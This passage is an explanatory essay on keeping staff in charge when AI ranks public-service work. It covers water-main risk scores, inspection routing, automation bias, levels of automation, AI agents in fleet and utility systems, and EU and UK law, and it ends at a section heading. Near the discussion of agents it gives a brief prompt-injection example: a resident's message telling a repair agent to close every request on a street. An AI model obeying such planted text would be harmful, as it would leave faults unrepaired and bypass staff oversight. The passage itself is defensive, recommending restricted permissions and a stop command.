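# Keeping final decisions with staff when AI ranks public-service work

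## How a ranked work list shapes what gets done

Cities and utilities have more work waiting than people to do it. A large water utility owns thousands of miles of pipe and replaces a few dozen miles a year, and a health department cannot send an inspector to every restaurant every month. Many public bodies now start with a ranking system, software that scores pending work or assets by risk and lists them in order for staff. Under the usual policy, the ranking is advice, and a decision-maker (a named employee or team) chooses the work and answers for the choice. Whether this happens in practice depends mostly on daily working conditions, such as how many minutes a supervisor has for each item and whether she can see anything the software left out.

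Tucson, Arizona, has used such a system for several years. WaterWorld's *City of Tucson Water Department employs machine learning* (2020) reported that in August 2020 the department picked the software company VODA.ai to predict failures across more than 4,600 miles of mains, with new predictions every quarter. The television station WSFL counts the tool among the successful uses of AI in American city halls, and in October 2025 WaterWorld's *Data-Driven Savings* (2025) credited it with $5.4 million in avoided costs. The vendor sponsored that article, so the figure is the vendor's claim. The article also reports that Tucson Water used the predictions to argue for road designs that left pipes in the ground, so a ranking can move work away from some streets as well as towards others.

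Other utilities are doing something similar. WSHU's *Suffolk County Water Authority uses AI to prevent water main breaks* (2026) describes one on Long Island. Wastewater Digest's *Michigan utility expands asset management partnership following successful pilot* reports that crews in Genesee County, Michigan, photograph equipment and software turns the photographs into condition scores, which feed the county's work-order platform and its capital planning. In Raleigh, a city contractor is updating a predictor of sewer-main failures that university students first built.

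### From record to work order

A stretch of water main under a residential street enters the process as a row of records listing its year of installation, material, soil and past leaks. The Los Angeles Department of Water and Power (LADWP), for example, looks at how many leaks a main has had, how close together they were and of what type, according to its *2025-26 Water Infrastructure Plan* (2026). Tucson's inputs range from manual inspection reports to satellite imagery, according to Govlaunch's *Tucson, AZ adopts daVinci ML platform for AI-enabled analysis of water pipes*. If a leak is missing from the records, every later step goes ahead without it.

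From the records come two estimates. Likelihood of failure is the estimated probability that the asset fails within a stated period, and consequence of failure is the estimated harm or cost if it does. Tucson's system combines the two into a single risk score for each section of pipe. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply:

risk = likelihood of failure × consequence of failure

An invented example shows why the combination matters. A small main with a 1-in-10 chance of breaking this year and a $10,000 repair bill has an expected loss of $1,000. A large transmission main with a 1-in-1,000 chance and a $40 million bill has an expected loss of $40,000. Sorting by likelihood alone puts the small main far ahead, but sorting by expected loss puts the large one first, so the order depends on a choice someone made before the list existed.

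The software then turns scores into ranks, which don't show how far apart the scores were. Scores of 0.031 and 0.030 are practically the same estimate, but they become ranks 211 and 212, and if there is money for 211 sections, only the first of the two is funded.

An engineer then reviews the upper part of the list, comparing it with what the crews know and what else is happening in those streets. She may make an override, a staff decision to depart from the ranking by adding, removing or moving an item. After this review, staff can issue a work order, the instruction that sends a crew to a particular street on a particular date. For a water main, the work order can come years later, because the utility still has to design the project, obtain permits and coordinate with other departments.

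A restaurant inspection can go through the same steps in a day. The records are past violations, complaints and the time since the last visit, and Boston has piloted a ranking for its inspectors. The New York City Office of Technology and Innovation's *Summary of Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools*, a directory covering 2021, describes two of the steps in detail. The city's health department runs a program that scans Yelp reviews and Twitter posts for signs of food poisoning. Each review or post gets a "sick score", which rises with words such as "vomit" and, for Yelp reviews, when several people fell ill or the delay between meal and illness fits food poisoning. Staff read everything that scores at or above a threshold, judge whether it describes an illness that might have come from a restaurant, and ask the writer to get in touch.

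The scheduling half comes from a different agency, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which inspects businesses. A supervisor there selects an inspector, a date, an area and a number of businesses. The software adds businesses to the route in order of inspection priority until it reaches that number, then rearranges the stops to reduce travel. The supervisor reviews and approves the route before the inspector sets off.

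### Where the crews run out

Staff don't have to follow an advisory ranking, but it still influences what gets done through its cut-off, the point in the list where the available crews or inspectors run out. In the New York routing tool, the cut-off is the number the supervisor typed in.

Los Angeles shows how much high-priority work a cut-off can leave waiting. Engineers there give each water main a letter grade for likelihood and consequence of failure, with no AI mentioned in the public account. The city has 6,780 miles of distribution mains and plans to replace about 45 of them this fiscal year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A.’s dangerous game of triage as aging water system hits breaking point* (2026). The Los Angeles Department of Water and Power classes about 6% of its mains, or roughly 400 miles, as high priority, but only about 15 of the 45 miles carry that rating. At that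 rate, replacing the high-priority mains would take some 27 years, assuming no more pipe decays into that class. It would still take about nine years if crews replaced only high-priority mains.

The other 30 miles have lower ratings, probably in part because the utility tries to dig where another department is already digging, which spares residents a second round of roadworks. That may well be sensible, but it means some high-priority mains wait while crews replace moderate ones, so the work doesn't follow the order of the list even where engineers made the list themselves.

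On 16 July 2026, a 36-inch water trunk line from 1916 burst in West Hollywood and sent about 17 million gallons into the neighborhood. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Century-old ruptured water main in West Hollywood was slated for replacement* (2026) reported that the line was already a high-priority project, with $280 million budgeted for it and a smaller parallel pipe, but that LADWP had scheduled construction to start in 2031. Because the line was already a high priority, a better score would not have helped. Replacing it sooner would have required more capacity or a decision to put it ahead of another line.

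Someone in Los Angeles had written down a date, but for most items below a cut-off, nobody has set a date or made a decision. New York's child-protection agency investigates about 56,000 cases a year, and its quality-assurance unit can give about 3,000 of them an additional review. A model picks the 3,000 with the highest predicted likelihood of severe harm. The other 53,000 investigations carry on as normal, and nobody has looked at each one and decided it didn't need the extra review. The same is true of a business that ranks one place too low to be on an inspector's route. If the supervisor's screen shows only the route, she can carefully approve every stop and never learn which business came next. That business can fall just below the cut-off again when the software draws up the next list.

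Small sorting rules can decide which cases wait. New York's fire department gives each of about 330,000 buildings a risk score from 1 (highest risk) to 9, and within each score it ranks buildings with more residents first. If inspectors can get through only half of the buildings scored 2, those with the fewest residents wait, even though their risk score is the same. An earlier version of the system flagged roughly 15% of the city's buildings as high-risk and directed inspectors to those, according to *How New York City Can Use Artificial Intelligence* (Appel, 2026).

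An item below the cut-off for one kind of work may still qualify for another. The manager of Nob Hill Water, a small utility in Yakima, Washington, said in Esri's *Utility Upgrades Water Infrastructure with Machine Learning* (2020) that every utility has more main to replace than its budget covers. (Esri sells mapping software and works with the ranking's vendor.) Her staff used the predictions to decide which valves to open and close as maintenance, so that crews could limit the damage if a main broke. This maintenance is cheap, so its cut-off is much further down the list than the one for replacement.

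### Approving everything, and trusting nothing

Staff review is supposed to catch what the ranking gets wrong. It can fail in two opposite ways.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output without enough checking, or to miss what the system fails to flag. For example, a supervisor might approve the morning's route of twelve restaurants because it looks complete, even though one of them closed in March and a restaurant missing from the route drew two complaints the night before that have not yet reached the database. The supervisor could have found both problems by spending five minutes with the files.

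A case from Calgary, Alberta, comes close to this, although people rather than software made the rating, so it was not automation bias in the strict sense. The Bearspaw South feeder main carried up to 60% of the city's drinking water. In 2015 a city assessment rated it "low priority", partly because staff believed that the well-drained gravel around it would hold little of the salt that corrodes such pipes. The Bearspaw South Feedermain Independent Review Panel (2026) found that they had no inspection evidence for this. The pipe burst in June 2024, and water restrictions lasted nearly four months. Investigators then found high levels of chlorides in the soil near several sections, probably from road salt, according to Global News' *Failure of Bearspaw feeder main was assessed as ‘low probability’* (2024). The low rating had directed money and attention elsewhere for nine years without anyone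 digging to check it, and a rating from software can do that just as easily.

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a system's advice after seeing it err, even when it is more accurate than one's own judgment. For example, an inspector might visit two top-ranked restaurants in a week, find both kitchens spotless, and from then on pick his stops from memory. But even a good ranking often produces weeks like that. If its hit rate, the share of inspected items in which the predicted problem is found, is 40%, two visits in a row will both find nothing 36% of the time. If the inspector's own picks have a hit rate of 30%, he will find fewer problems than he would have with the ranking, and he is unlikely to notice unless someone keeps count.

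A documented case is harder to find, because disuse alone proves little. New York's Department of Correction has a tool from 2017 for placing people in its housing units, meant to reduce conflict. The department's entry in the city directory describes the placement process as "seldom, if ever, used" and gives no reason. Staff may have distrusted the tool. It may also have been slow or bad, in which case they were right to ignore it.

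Homebase, the city's program for keeping households out of homeless shelters, guards against this failure. Because research had found that staff could not accurately predict which households would end up in a shelter, the program moved to a scored questionnaire with a threshold for extra help. Workers can override only a limited number of results, each with a supervisor's permission.

### Authority on paper and authority in use

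A policy that staff make the final decision gives them formal authority. To exercise it in daily work, they need the power, time and information to accept, change or reject the ranking before anyone assigns the work. They also need colleagues to act on their objections.

Calgary's councillors had formal authority over the water utility, but former members from the past 20 years told Global News (2026) that they had not known how critical the Bearspaw main was. The review panel found that reports to council were occasional and general, and that even senior managers saw risks only in broad corporate categories where no single pipe stood out. The utility's plans marked the main for inspection in 2017, 2020 and 2022, but requests to take it out of service were sent elsewhere or left waiting, and no inspection happened. Without a consistent way to escalate these requests or assign responsibility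 for them, staff who knew about the pipe could not get it shut down, and councillors did not know a decision was needed.

The mayor in 2024, Jyoti Gondek, disputed that the city had neglected the pipe, and officials pointed to an inspection they were preparing for that autumn. In a later provincial inspection report, however, David Goldie called the problem systemic and found that officials had left five of nine priority recommendations from a 2015 review out of the material they gave councillors, according to Global News' *Calgary water system had ‘systemic’ issues before pipe failure* (2026).

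Supervisors must approve every route from New York's business-inspection tool, but they may not have enough time to use that authority well. For example, a supervisor with twenty minutes to approve routes for ten inspectors, each with eight stops, would have 15 seconds per stop, enough to recognize a name but not to open a file. Staff can also lack information. In the child-protection agency, neither the reviewers nor the investigators see the model's scores. There may be a good reason for that, since a reviewer who knows the score might read the case differently, but it leaves them little basis for arguing that the model picked the wrong case.

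A Homebase worker has less formal authority than that supervisor, because her overrides are capped and her boss must agree to each one. She may still have more authority in practice if she has the household's answers in front of her and the time to argue for an exception.

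## Dividing decisions between the system and staff

A public body needs to list its decisions one by one and write next to each how much the software may decide and who is responsible for the result. A rule that staff make the final decision is too general to run a department on. A repair desk, for example, decides whether two callers are reporting the same leak, which crew goes out first, whether a job can wait until spring and when to close it. Software can reasonably make some of these decisions. A clerk can usually separate two calls that the software wrongly treated as one, but wrongly putting off a repair can flood a street.

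### Four levels

Four levels are enough for most of this work: the system informs, recommends, acts unless staff stop it, or acts within set limits.

A system can inform staff, giving them a fact or an estimate and leaving the choice to them, or it can also recommend what to do. Truck News' *Samsara aims to take guesswork out of maintenance decisions* describes a product demonstration in which Samsara's fleet-management software did both for a truck with a faulty exhaust pressure sensor. The software estimated that the repair would cost $100 to $800 now, and that there was a 22% chance of a worse fault within about 500 miles, which would cost about $2,800 to fix. It recommended letting the driver finish the route before the repair.

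A manager can use the estimates to check that advice. If the risk builds evenly, a driver with 100 miles left has about a 4.4% chance of the worse fault, which adds roughly $90 to $120 to the expected repair bill. Turning the truck around probably costs more than that. But if the truck is a snowplow and a storm is due tonight, the manager may want it in the shop now, and the software may not have any information about the storm.

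A system that acts unless staff stop it first announces its plan and then waits. For example, it might publish the next day's inspection order at 3 p.m. and put it into effect at 7 a.m. unless the supervisor changes it. The weakness is that a lack of response counts as approval, even if the supervisor is out sick, so the software should wait if nobody has opened the list. The waiting period must also give staff enough time to check the proposals.

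When a system acts within set limits, staff choose the limits beforehand and the software decides each case within them without staff approval. For example, it might approve any repair under $250. Staff can reverse a bad approval, but they don't make the final decision on each repair. A public body that uses this level shouldn't tell residents otherwise.

### Where the levels come from

Engineers have described automation in levels since 1978, when Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published a ten-level scale. It runs from a computer that offers no help to one that acts and ignores the human operator. At one of the middle levels, the operator has a limited time to veto an action. The four levels above are a shortened version of that scale.

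A single system can have several levels of automation at once. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides automation into four functions: gathering information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each can be anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic. For a water main, the four functions are collecting the leak records, estimating the risk, choosing which section to replace and issuing the work order. A utility can automate the first two almost completely and have people do the other two.

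If a record of who decides what gives the whole system a single label, it can hide an automatic step. Suppose that before drawing up the list, the software drops complaints more than a year old. The system may be labelled "recommends", but it has already decided which complaints count, and the supervisor never sees the ones it dropped.

Parasuraman and colleagues judged a design first by its effects on the people working with it, including their workload, their awareness of what is going on, complacency and loss of skills. Their secondary criteria were reliability and the consequences of mistakes. They also noted that automation changes people's work and can require new coordination. If software reorders a queue at noon, for instance, someone has to phone the inspectors already on the road.

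Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how people work with automation, agreed with an earlier commentator that models like this one may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that their predictions often don't match practice. A supervisor with 15 seconds per stop will probably approve whatever she sees, even if the policy says that the system only recommends. The levels are useful for writing down how decisions should be made, but someone still has to check whether they are made that way.

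### Choosing a level

Five tests help to choose a level for each decision. The first is how easily staff can undo a mistake. A supervisor can restore an inspection order in a minute, but a utility that has dug up the wrong street can't get the money back. Whether anyone would notice the mistake also matters. If the software wrongly closes a resident's request, staff can reopen it only if somebody finds out.

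The price of a job often doesn't reflect the possible harm. An $80 brake part falls under almost any spending limit, but a truck with bad brakes can kill someone. The test should use the worst harm that could plausibly follow, because an average gives too little weight to rare disasters.

For small, reversible decisions, simple arithmetic can show whether a human review is worth the time. It is worthwhile when:

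chance that the system is wrong × chance that the reviewer catches it × cost of the mistake > cost of the review

As an invented example, suppose a three-minute review costs $2 in staff time, the system is wrong in one of every 20 cases, and the reviewer catches 60% of its mistakes. If a wrongly closed request costs the city $200 in repeat visits and complaints, each review saves $6 on average and is worth doing. If a badly ordered inspection costs $10, each review saves only 30 cents, which is less than the review costs. If reviewers get tired and catch only 10% of the wrong closures, each of those reviews saves $1 and no longer pays for itself, even though the system makes no more mistakes than before. The city should then try to fix the review before it considers dropping it.

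The arithmetic is a poor guide for decisions that affect a person's rights, such as cutting off a household's water or refusing a request. The person needs a reason and somebody to appeal to, and some laws require human involvement regardless of the other tests. These decisions should stay at the "informs" or "recommends" level.

A short deadline can justify more automation. If harm will follow within seconds, a person can't review the decision in time, so staff have to decide beforehand what the equipment should do. When there are months to decide, a public body has little excuse for letting software decide alone.

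The last test is whether staff have relevant information that the system lacks. A manager can take twenty recent jobs and ask the crews what they knew about each one that wasn't in the record. If the crews often knew something important, the decision belongs with them. If they rarely did, their review may add little or make decisions worse, which is why Homebase limits its workers' overrides.

A decision that could cause serious harm should stay with a person when there is time for one to act, even if the other four tests favor the software. The five answers therefore shouldn't be averaged.

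### Six decisions

The table applies the tests to six common decisions. The levels are suggestions, and a city could reasonably choose differently for some of them.

| Decision | Can staff undo it? | Possible harm, including to rights | Time available | What staff may know | Level | Decision-maker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering an inspection queue | Yes, the same day | Usually small | Hours | A restaurant has closed; a new complaint came in | Acts unless staff stop it | Inspection supervisor |
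| Deferring an item | Yes, until it fails | Small to very large | Weeks | What crews saw on site | Recommends | Asset manager |
| Dispatching a crew to a burst | Yes, by recalling the crew | Large if the crew is late | Minutes | Which roads are closed | Acts within set limits, outside the ranking | Duty dispatcher |
| Shutting off a main that feeds a hospital | Not quickly enough for some patients | Danger to life | Minutes to hours | How much water the hospital has stored | Informs | Duty operations manager |
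| Closing a resident's request | Yes, if someone notices | An unrepaired fault; no answer to the resident | Days | Whether the crew fixed the problem | Recommends | Service-desk lead |
| Approving the yearly replacement plan | Partly, until the utility signs contracts | Millions of dollars on the wrong streets | Months | Other roadworks, planned housing | Recommends | Chief engineer, then the board |

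The software may reorder routine visits in the inspection queue, but it should not push a visit past a legal deadline or take a business off the list. Either would be a deferral, which needs a person's decision.

The burst and the hospital main are both emergencies, but they get different levels because a mistake with the hospital main could do more harm. A false alarm about a burst wastes a crew's trip, so the software can page the on-call crew as soon as an alarm meets conditions that staff have set. The dispatcher can then redirect or recall the crew. Closing the wrong valve could leave a dialysis ward without water, so the operations manager needs to phone the hospital first. She may learn that its storage tank is half empty.

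Waiting can also do harm, since the burst may be flooding a basement full of electrical equipment. The utility should settle as much as it can beforehand: which valves isolate the main, whether another main can supply the hospital, whom to call, and whether the manager may act if nobody answers.

Closing duplicate requests is mostly clerical work. If six people report the same pothole, the software can link their requests to one job within set limits, provided that each person still hears when a crew has filled it. But closing the last open request takes the pothole itself off the list, so the service-desk lead should first have evidence of the repair, such as a photograph.

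A utility also needs to decide who may change the criteria behind its yearly plan. VODA.ai, Tucson's supplier, announced an assistant for water utilities in *VODA.ai Introduces Advisor, a Conversational and Agentic Decision Support AI* (2026). The company says users will be able to ask in ordinary language for a project plan or for different criteria and settings, and that the product will reach customers later in 2026. Its chief technology officer said, "Every person at a utility should be able to turn data into a decision." Giving every employee access to the analysis is a good aim, but a utility shouldn't let every employee make the decision. If someone asks the assistant to give traffic disruption more weight, whole streets can drop below the cut-off even though their pipes haven't changed. The chief engineer should approve the criteria before seeing the resulting list, and the board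 should see both.

### Keeping urgent duties out of the ranking

A ranking sorts jobs that compete for the same crews. A burst main or a cluster of food-poisoning complaints shouldn't have to compete, because the public body must respond whatever else is waiting. If such a job is ranked, the software may score it too low, perhaps because the address is new and has no history. Rankings are also produced on a timetable, and quarterly predictions like Tucson's suit pipe replacement but are too infrequent to help with a burst.

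It is safer to write a short list of triggers that send a job straight to the person on duty. The list would include water coming up through the road, two unrelated customers falling ill after eating at the same restaurant, and an inspection whose legal deadline is close.

The department sets aside capacity for these urgent jobs before it uses the ranking. If its inspectors can make 80 visits a day and urgent work usually takes ten, the cut-off comes after the 70th business in the ranking. On days with fewer urgent jobs, inspectors continue from the 71st. The trigger list needs an owner who can refuse additions. Otherwise, staff may have to treat every councillor's request as urgent, and the ten urgent visits could become thirty.

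Separating the system's decisions from the staff's makes the ranking easier to judge. A system that ranks a flooded street first looks accurate, but the city already knew about the flooding from the first caller.

### Putting a name to each deferral

Putting a job off for a year often seems low-risk, and it can seem just as low-risk the next year. But a main with a 2% chance of failing each year has about a 15% chance of failing within eight years (1 − 0.98⁸), even if its condition doesn't get worse. Software that ranks the main afresh each year shows 2% every time, so someone has to look at the total risk over the whole delay.

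In Washington, DC, a large sewer pipe that collapsed in January 2026 had been due for replacement since 2018. Its owner, the utility DC Water, said permitting delays had stalled the project. The collapse released an estimated 300 million gallons of raw sewage into the Potomac River, and repair costs have risen to as much as $60 million, according to FOX 5 DC's *Head of DC Water stepping down, agency confirms*. The article mentions no ranking system, and a higher rank would not have produced a permit. Still, the long delay shows why a deferral needs regular review even after a utility has agreed to do the work. A manager accountable for the delay can ask each year whether it is still acceptable and whether the pipe needs extra inspections or a temporary bypass in the meantime.

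The record of a deferral should contain the decision-maker's name, the reason, the date of the next review and what would bring the job forward, such as another leak. If the pipe then fails, the council can ask that person what she knew and why she waited, which it couldn't usefully do if the job had been deferred on its score alone.

A manager can't write a separate reason for each of thousands of items, but she can sign off on the low-consequence ones as a group and individually review those whose failure would be serious. If 60 of 4,000 deferred pipe sections serve hospitals or have no backup, she would spend ten hours a year reviewing each for ten minutes.

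### When software opens and closes work orders

A ranked list has no effect until someone acts on it. An AI agent, software built on a language model that can carry out steps itself, can also draft the work order, approve it and close it. When a utility adds an agent to its ranking system, the system may therefore move from "recommends" to "acts within set limits" without anyone deciding that it should.

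DC Water's AI agents do administrative work. Employees used to pull lists of people to contact from spreadsheets and track the outreach by hand, but an agent now does this from start to finish, according to the American Water Works Association's *An AI series* (2026). Another agent, which staff named Felicia Forms, finds forms. Nearly 70% of the utility's employees use AI tools for repetitive or summary tasks.

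Most of this work easily passes the tests, since an employee can send a missed reminder the next day. Summaries need more care because the software may leave out the one paragraph that matters in a 100-page document. DC Water's staff also use AI for board reporting, where a bad summary could keep a warning from the board, much as one failed to reach Calgary's councillors.

Fleet maintenance has gone further in giving decisions to software. Fleetio, an Alabama company that sells maintenance software, released its AI Service Advisor to all its fleet customers in September 2026. According to the company's account in The Trucker, the product drafts work orders, approves low-risk repairs within policies that each customer sets, and automatically resolves more than 2,000 maintenance issues a month. *The Fleet Shop Gets an AI Assistant* (Gribbins, 2026) also describes approval of routine work within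 the fleet's limits.

Those three steps carry different risks. A draft does little harm if a person has to approve it. Wrongly approving a job usually wastes money, while wrongly closing one leaves the fault in the vehicle and removes it from the list, so nobody has a reason to look again. A city that copies this arrangement for its own repairs should set tighter limits on closing jobs than on approving them.

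One customer, the fleet administration manager at Ramos Oil, said she saves about an hour and a half a day because she no longer goes through every work order line by line. The software flags the items that need a closer look. She also said one person could never catch everything, which is surely true. But if she now reads only the flagged items, she will miss whatever the software misses. Reading a few unflagged lines each week would give her some idea of how much the software misses.

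Limits on automated decisions can also rise over time. Fleetio (2026) reported that a construction-services customer had raised its limit from $250 to $2,000, and presented the increase as a sign of trust. The customer may have had good reasons, but a good record on $200 repairs is weak evidence of how well the system will handle $1,900 ones, which are probably different kinds of jobs. A limit per repair also doesn't cap total spending, since a hundred approvals at $1,900 come to $190,000. A public body would also need a monthly cap and a named manager who must approve any increase in writing.

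Xylem Vue, a water-software vendor, similarly recommends that utilities start with advisory systems and add automation as trust and organizational maturity grow, according to Water Online's *Human-AI Integration Is Redefining Digital Water Management Operations*. The company also advises them to define which critical decisions need human validation. Starting with advice is sensible, but trust is a poor basis for adding automation, since it can grow simply because nobody is checking the system's work. A count of the system's mistakes would be a better basis.

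ServiceUp (2026), another vendor, lets fleet operators choose between manual, "co-pilot" and fully autonomous "autopilot" modes. Its agents check repair estimates against price caps and warranty rules, approve routine ones in seconds and send unusual ones to a person. The company says humans are always in control, but on autopilot they exercise that control mainly by setting policies in advance and handling the cases the software sends them. If the software misclassifies an unusual estimate as routine, it can approve the estimate without anyone seeing it.

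Agents also bring a security problem that an ordinary ranking doesn't have. Water Online's *AI Is Already Entering The Water Sector* discusses warnings about connecting agents to critical infrastructure and about prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that a language model will read. Its six writers, who are preparing a guide for the sector, think there is some truth in both the enthusiasm and the warnings. In a repair system, a resident's message could tell the agent to close every request on the street. An agent that reads messages from the public should therefore not be able to close requests on its own.

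Account permissions are the most reliable way to enforce a level. If the written policy is "recommends", the agent's account in the work-order platform should only be able to create drafts. The limit then holds even if the agent misreads its instructions. Staff also need a stop command that halts tasks already under way, as Water Online's *A Water Utility's AI Stop Command Must Reach Every Pending Task* argues.

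### Written authority on the power grid

Electricity companies faced the problem of written authority long before AI agents existed. When a power grid is close to failing, its operators may have to shed load, which means cutting power to some customers so that everyone else keeps theirs. The cuts hurt people, and operators may have only minutes to decide.

In *Reliability Responsibilities and Authorities* (2005), NERC, which writes reliability standards for the North American grid, gave each transmission operator "clear decision-making authority to take whatever actions are needed" to keep its area reliable. That is broad enough to cover load shedding. But a transmission operator here is an organization, so it still has to give that authority to the people in its control room. Similarly, a city whose policy gives the final decision to "the department" still has to give that authority to specific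 staff.

Rules for emergency plans are more specific. PJM (2026), which runs the grid in a large part of the eastern United States, posted a standard in June that requires plans to set out roles and responsibilities for activating them. The plans must also cover load shedding, including manual shedding under an operator's control and automatic shedding when voltage or frequency falls too low. In automatic shedding, the system acts within set limits because the grid can collapse faster than a person can react. MRO, a regional reliability body, explains in *Managing Periods of Bulk Power System Instability (Part 2)* that regional transmission operators and the system operators at member organizations carry out manual shedding. When a shortage affects a whole area, they typically rotate the power cuts.

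NERC also treats unused authority as a failure. In NERC's *Review of TOP-001-1a*, an organization violates the rule if it lacks the authority to act, and apparently commits a more severe violation if it has that authority but fails to use it in an emergency. A later version, *Transmission Operations*, explicitly requires each transmission operator to "act to maintain the reliability" of its area. A city could apply the same principle to its ranking system. A supervisor who knows that a main is failing but leaves it off the plan because the software ranked it low has not done her job.

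The comparison is limited because grid operators usually see the results of a decision quickly, while a deferred main may last another ten years or burst next week. But the same way of writing down authority works well here. For the main that feeds the hospital, the entry could read: "The duty operations manager may close these four valves without prior approval if the burst threatens life or the electrical substation. She calls the hospital first if there is time, and tells the director afterwards. If she can't be reached within five minutes, the duty dispatcher has the same authority."

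## What laws and sector rules require of human oversight

A utility that writes down who may close which valve also has to check whether the law lets it divide the decision that way. The rules depend first on whether the AI ranks people or infrastructure, and then on where the public body is. Rules about people are older and mostly stricter than those about infrastructure, which are often voluntary, and the main EU duties don't start until December 2027.

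### A person or a pipe

A system's name doesn't always show whether it ranks people or things. A list of water meters due for disconnection is really a list of households. A restaurant ranking concerns a person if the owner trades under her own name, but a routine inspection probably doesn't affect her seriously enough to trigger the strictest rules. A pipe ranking that uses residents' complaints contains personal data, which the utility must protect, but the decision it supports is still about the pipe.

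For each decision, a public body can ask whether it changes an identifiable person's legal position or affects her life to a similar degree. Cutting off her water does, but delaying replacement of the water main under her street by a year almost certainly doesn't, even if she would have preferred it sooner.

| Where | Rule | Whom it binds | Rankings it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Public bodies and companies that handle personal data | Those behind serious decisions about a person |
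| EU | AI Act, high-risk duties | Suppliers and users of AI systems | Listed uses, including some in water and energy supply |
| UK | Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Public bodies and companies that handle personal data | Those behind serious decisions about a person |
| New York State | LOADinG Act | State agencies | Automated tools that the agencies use |
| US | White House budget office memorandum of April 2025 | Federal agencies | Those with a significant effect on rights or safety |
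| US and partner countries | CISA's principles for AI in operational technology | Nobody (voluntary) | AI connected to industrial equipment |
| Great Britain | Ofgem's AI guidance | Nobody (voluntary), written for the energy sector | Any AI in the sector |

Neither EU law normally applies to an American city, but one or both may apply to its vendor. The AI Act covers any company that places an AI system on the EU market, wherever the company is based, according to the Act's text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A city in Arizona could therefore ask its vendor for the documents the vendor prepares for European customers.

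### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. It applies when three conditions are all met: there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal effects for the person or affects them in a similarly significant way. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) treats this as a general ban, so a public body can break it even if nobody complains.

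There are three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorizes it and protects the person's rights, or the person has given explicit consent. A public body will usually need such a law, because someone who depends on the city for housing or water can hardly refuse consent freely.

A city may not be able to avoid these rules by having a member of staff sign each decision, as the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA ruling, shows. SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay loans. After a lender turned down a woman whom the court calls OQ, she asked SCHUFA for the data behind her score. The company gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but refused to disclose the factors and their weights, which it regarded as trade secrets. It also said that the lenders, not SCHUFA, made the loan decisions.

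The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 when a lender draws strongly on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused a consumer's application in almost all cases where the score was too low. If producing the score didn't count as a decision, the applicant could be left without an explanation. The scoring company wouldn't have to give one because it had decided nothing, and the bank couldn't explain a score that it hadn't calculated.

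How far this applies to a city office is less certain. The judges relied on the referring court's description of how lenders use the scores, so different evidence could lead to a different result (Verfassungsblog, 2023). The case also involved separate organizations. When a city scores its own residents and its staff act on the scores, the same body holds the reasoning and makes the decision, which makes the gap smaller. Still, relying on that difference would be risky for a city whose staff refuse nearly everyone below a certain score.

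The ruling could complicate good management. New York's Homebase program, for example, caps its workers' overrides. If a European city copied the cap, its decisions might become more accurate, but they would also depend more on the score, so the city would probably need a law authorizing the arrangement.

That law would have to include safeguards that, at a minimum, let the person get a human to intervene, give her own view and challenge the decision. The public body also has to use sound statistical methods, reduce errors and correct inaccurate data. On request, it must give her meaningful information about the logic involved. A city that buys its scores should make sure the contract entitles it to that information. Otherwise, it may be no more able to explain a score to a resident than OQ's lender was.

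The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened Britain's ban on solely automated decisions by replacing Article 22 of the UK GDPR. A decision now counts as solely automated if it has no meaningful human involvement, and anyone judging this must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person. A council may generally make such decisions if it tells people about them and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive information such as health data.

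A British council therefore has more freedom to automate than a German one, but it can't avoid the safeguards for automated decisions by having a clerk click "approve" on every case. If the clerk has no time to read the file, the council should treat the decision as automated and apply those safeguards.

### When a pipe ranking is a safety component

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems themselves, and its heaviest duties fall on uses it classes as high-risk. It defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to produce predictions, recommendations or decisions. Software that learns from past pipe breaks fits this definition. A spreadsheet that multiplies two grades by weights an engineer chose probably doesn't, although it could come under Article 22 if it scored people.

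The law divides duties between a provider, which develops the system or has it developed and supplies it under its own name, and a deployer, which uses it. A utility can be both. Raleigh has hired a contractor to update its own failure predictor. A European city that did the same and put the software into service under its own name would probably have the provider's duties as well as the deployer's.

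According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the high-risk list includes safety components used to manage and operate critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. It does not mention sewers. Other entries concern people, for example systems that assess who qualifies for public benefits or decide which emergency calls get a response first.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment signed in July, rewrote the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or if its failure may endanger them. Software used solely for non-safety purposes, such as making a service more efficient, doesn't qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

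A system that monitors water pressure to warn of dangerous bursts is fairly clearly a safety component, while a tool that only groups pipe replacements to save on roadworks fairly clearly isn't. A ranking of mains by likelihood and consequence of failure is somewhere in between. Part of its purpose is to prevent bursts that flood homes or cut off hospitals, which suggests it is high-risk. But a wrong ranking doesn't cause a burst by itself, and staff usually have months to notice the mistake. Both readings seem defensible, and the case for high-risk is stronger when staff have less time to check the ranking.

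The European Commission published draft guidelines on classifying AI systems as high-risk on 19 May 2026, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). They may help with borderline cases, but they predate the signed amendment. The *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) also state that they are not binding and that only the CJEU can interpret the law authoritatively.

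In the meantime, the vendor's own documents are important evidence, because under the Act a system's intended purpose depends on the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documentation. A vendor that advertises a ranking as a way to prevent dangerous bursts will find it hard to argue later that the product only improves efficiency. A utility can ask for the vendor's classification, with reasons, before it signs the contract.

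The law firm Cuatrecasas reports that, under the Commission's draft, keeping the final decision with staff doesn't take a system out of the high-risk class, because classification depends on the system's intended purpose. A separate exception covers listed systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they do only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, but it doesn't apply to systems that profile people.

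### What the provider and the user must do

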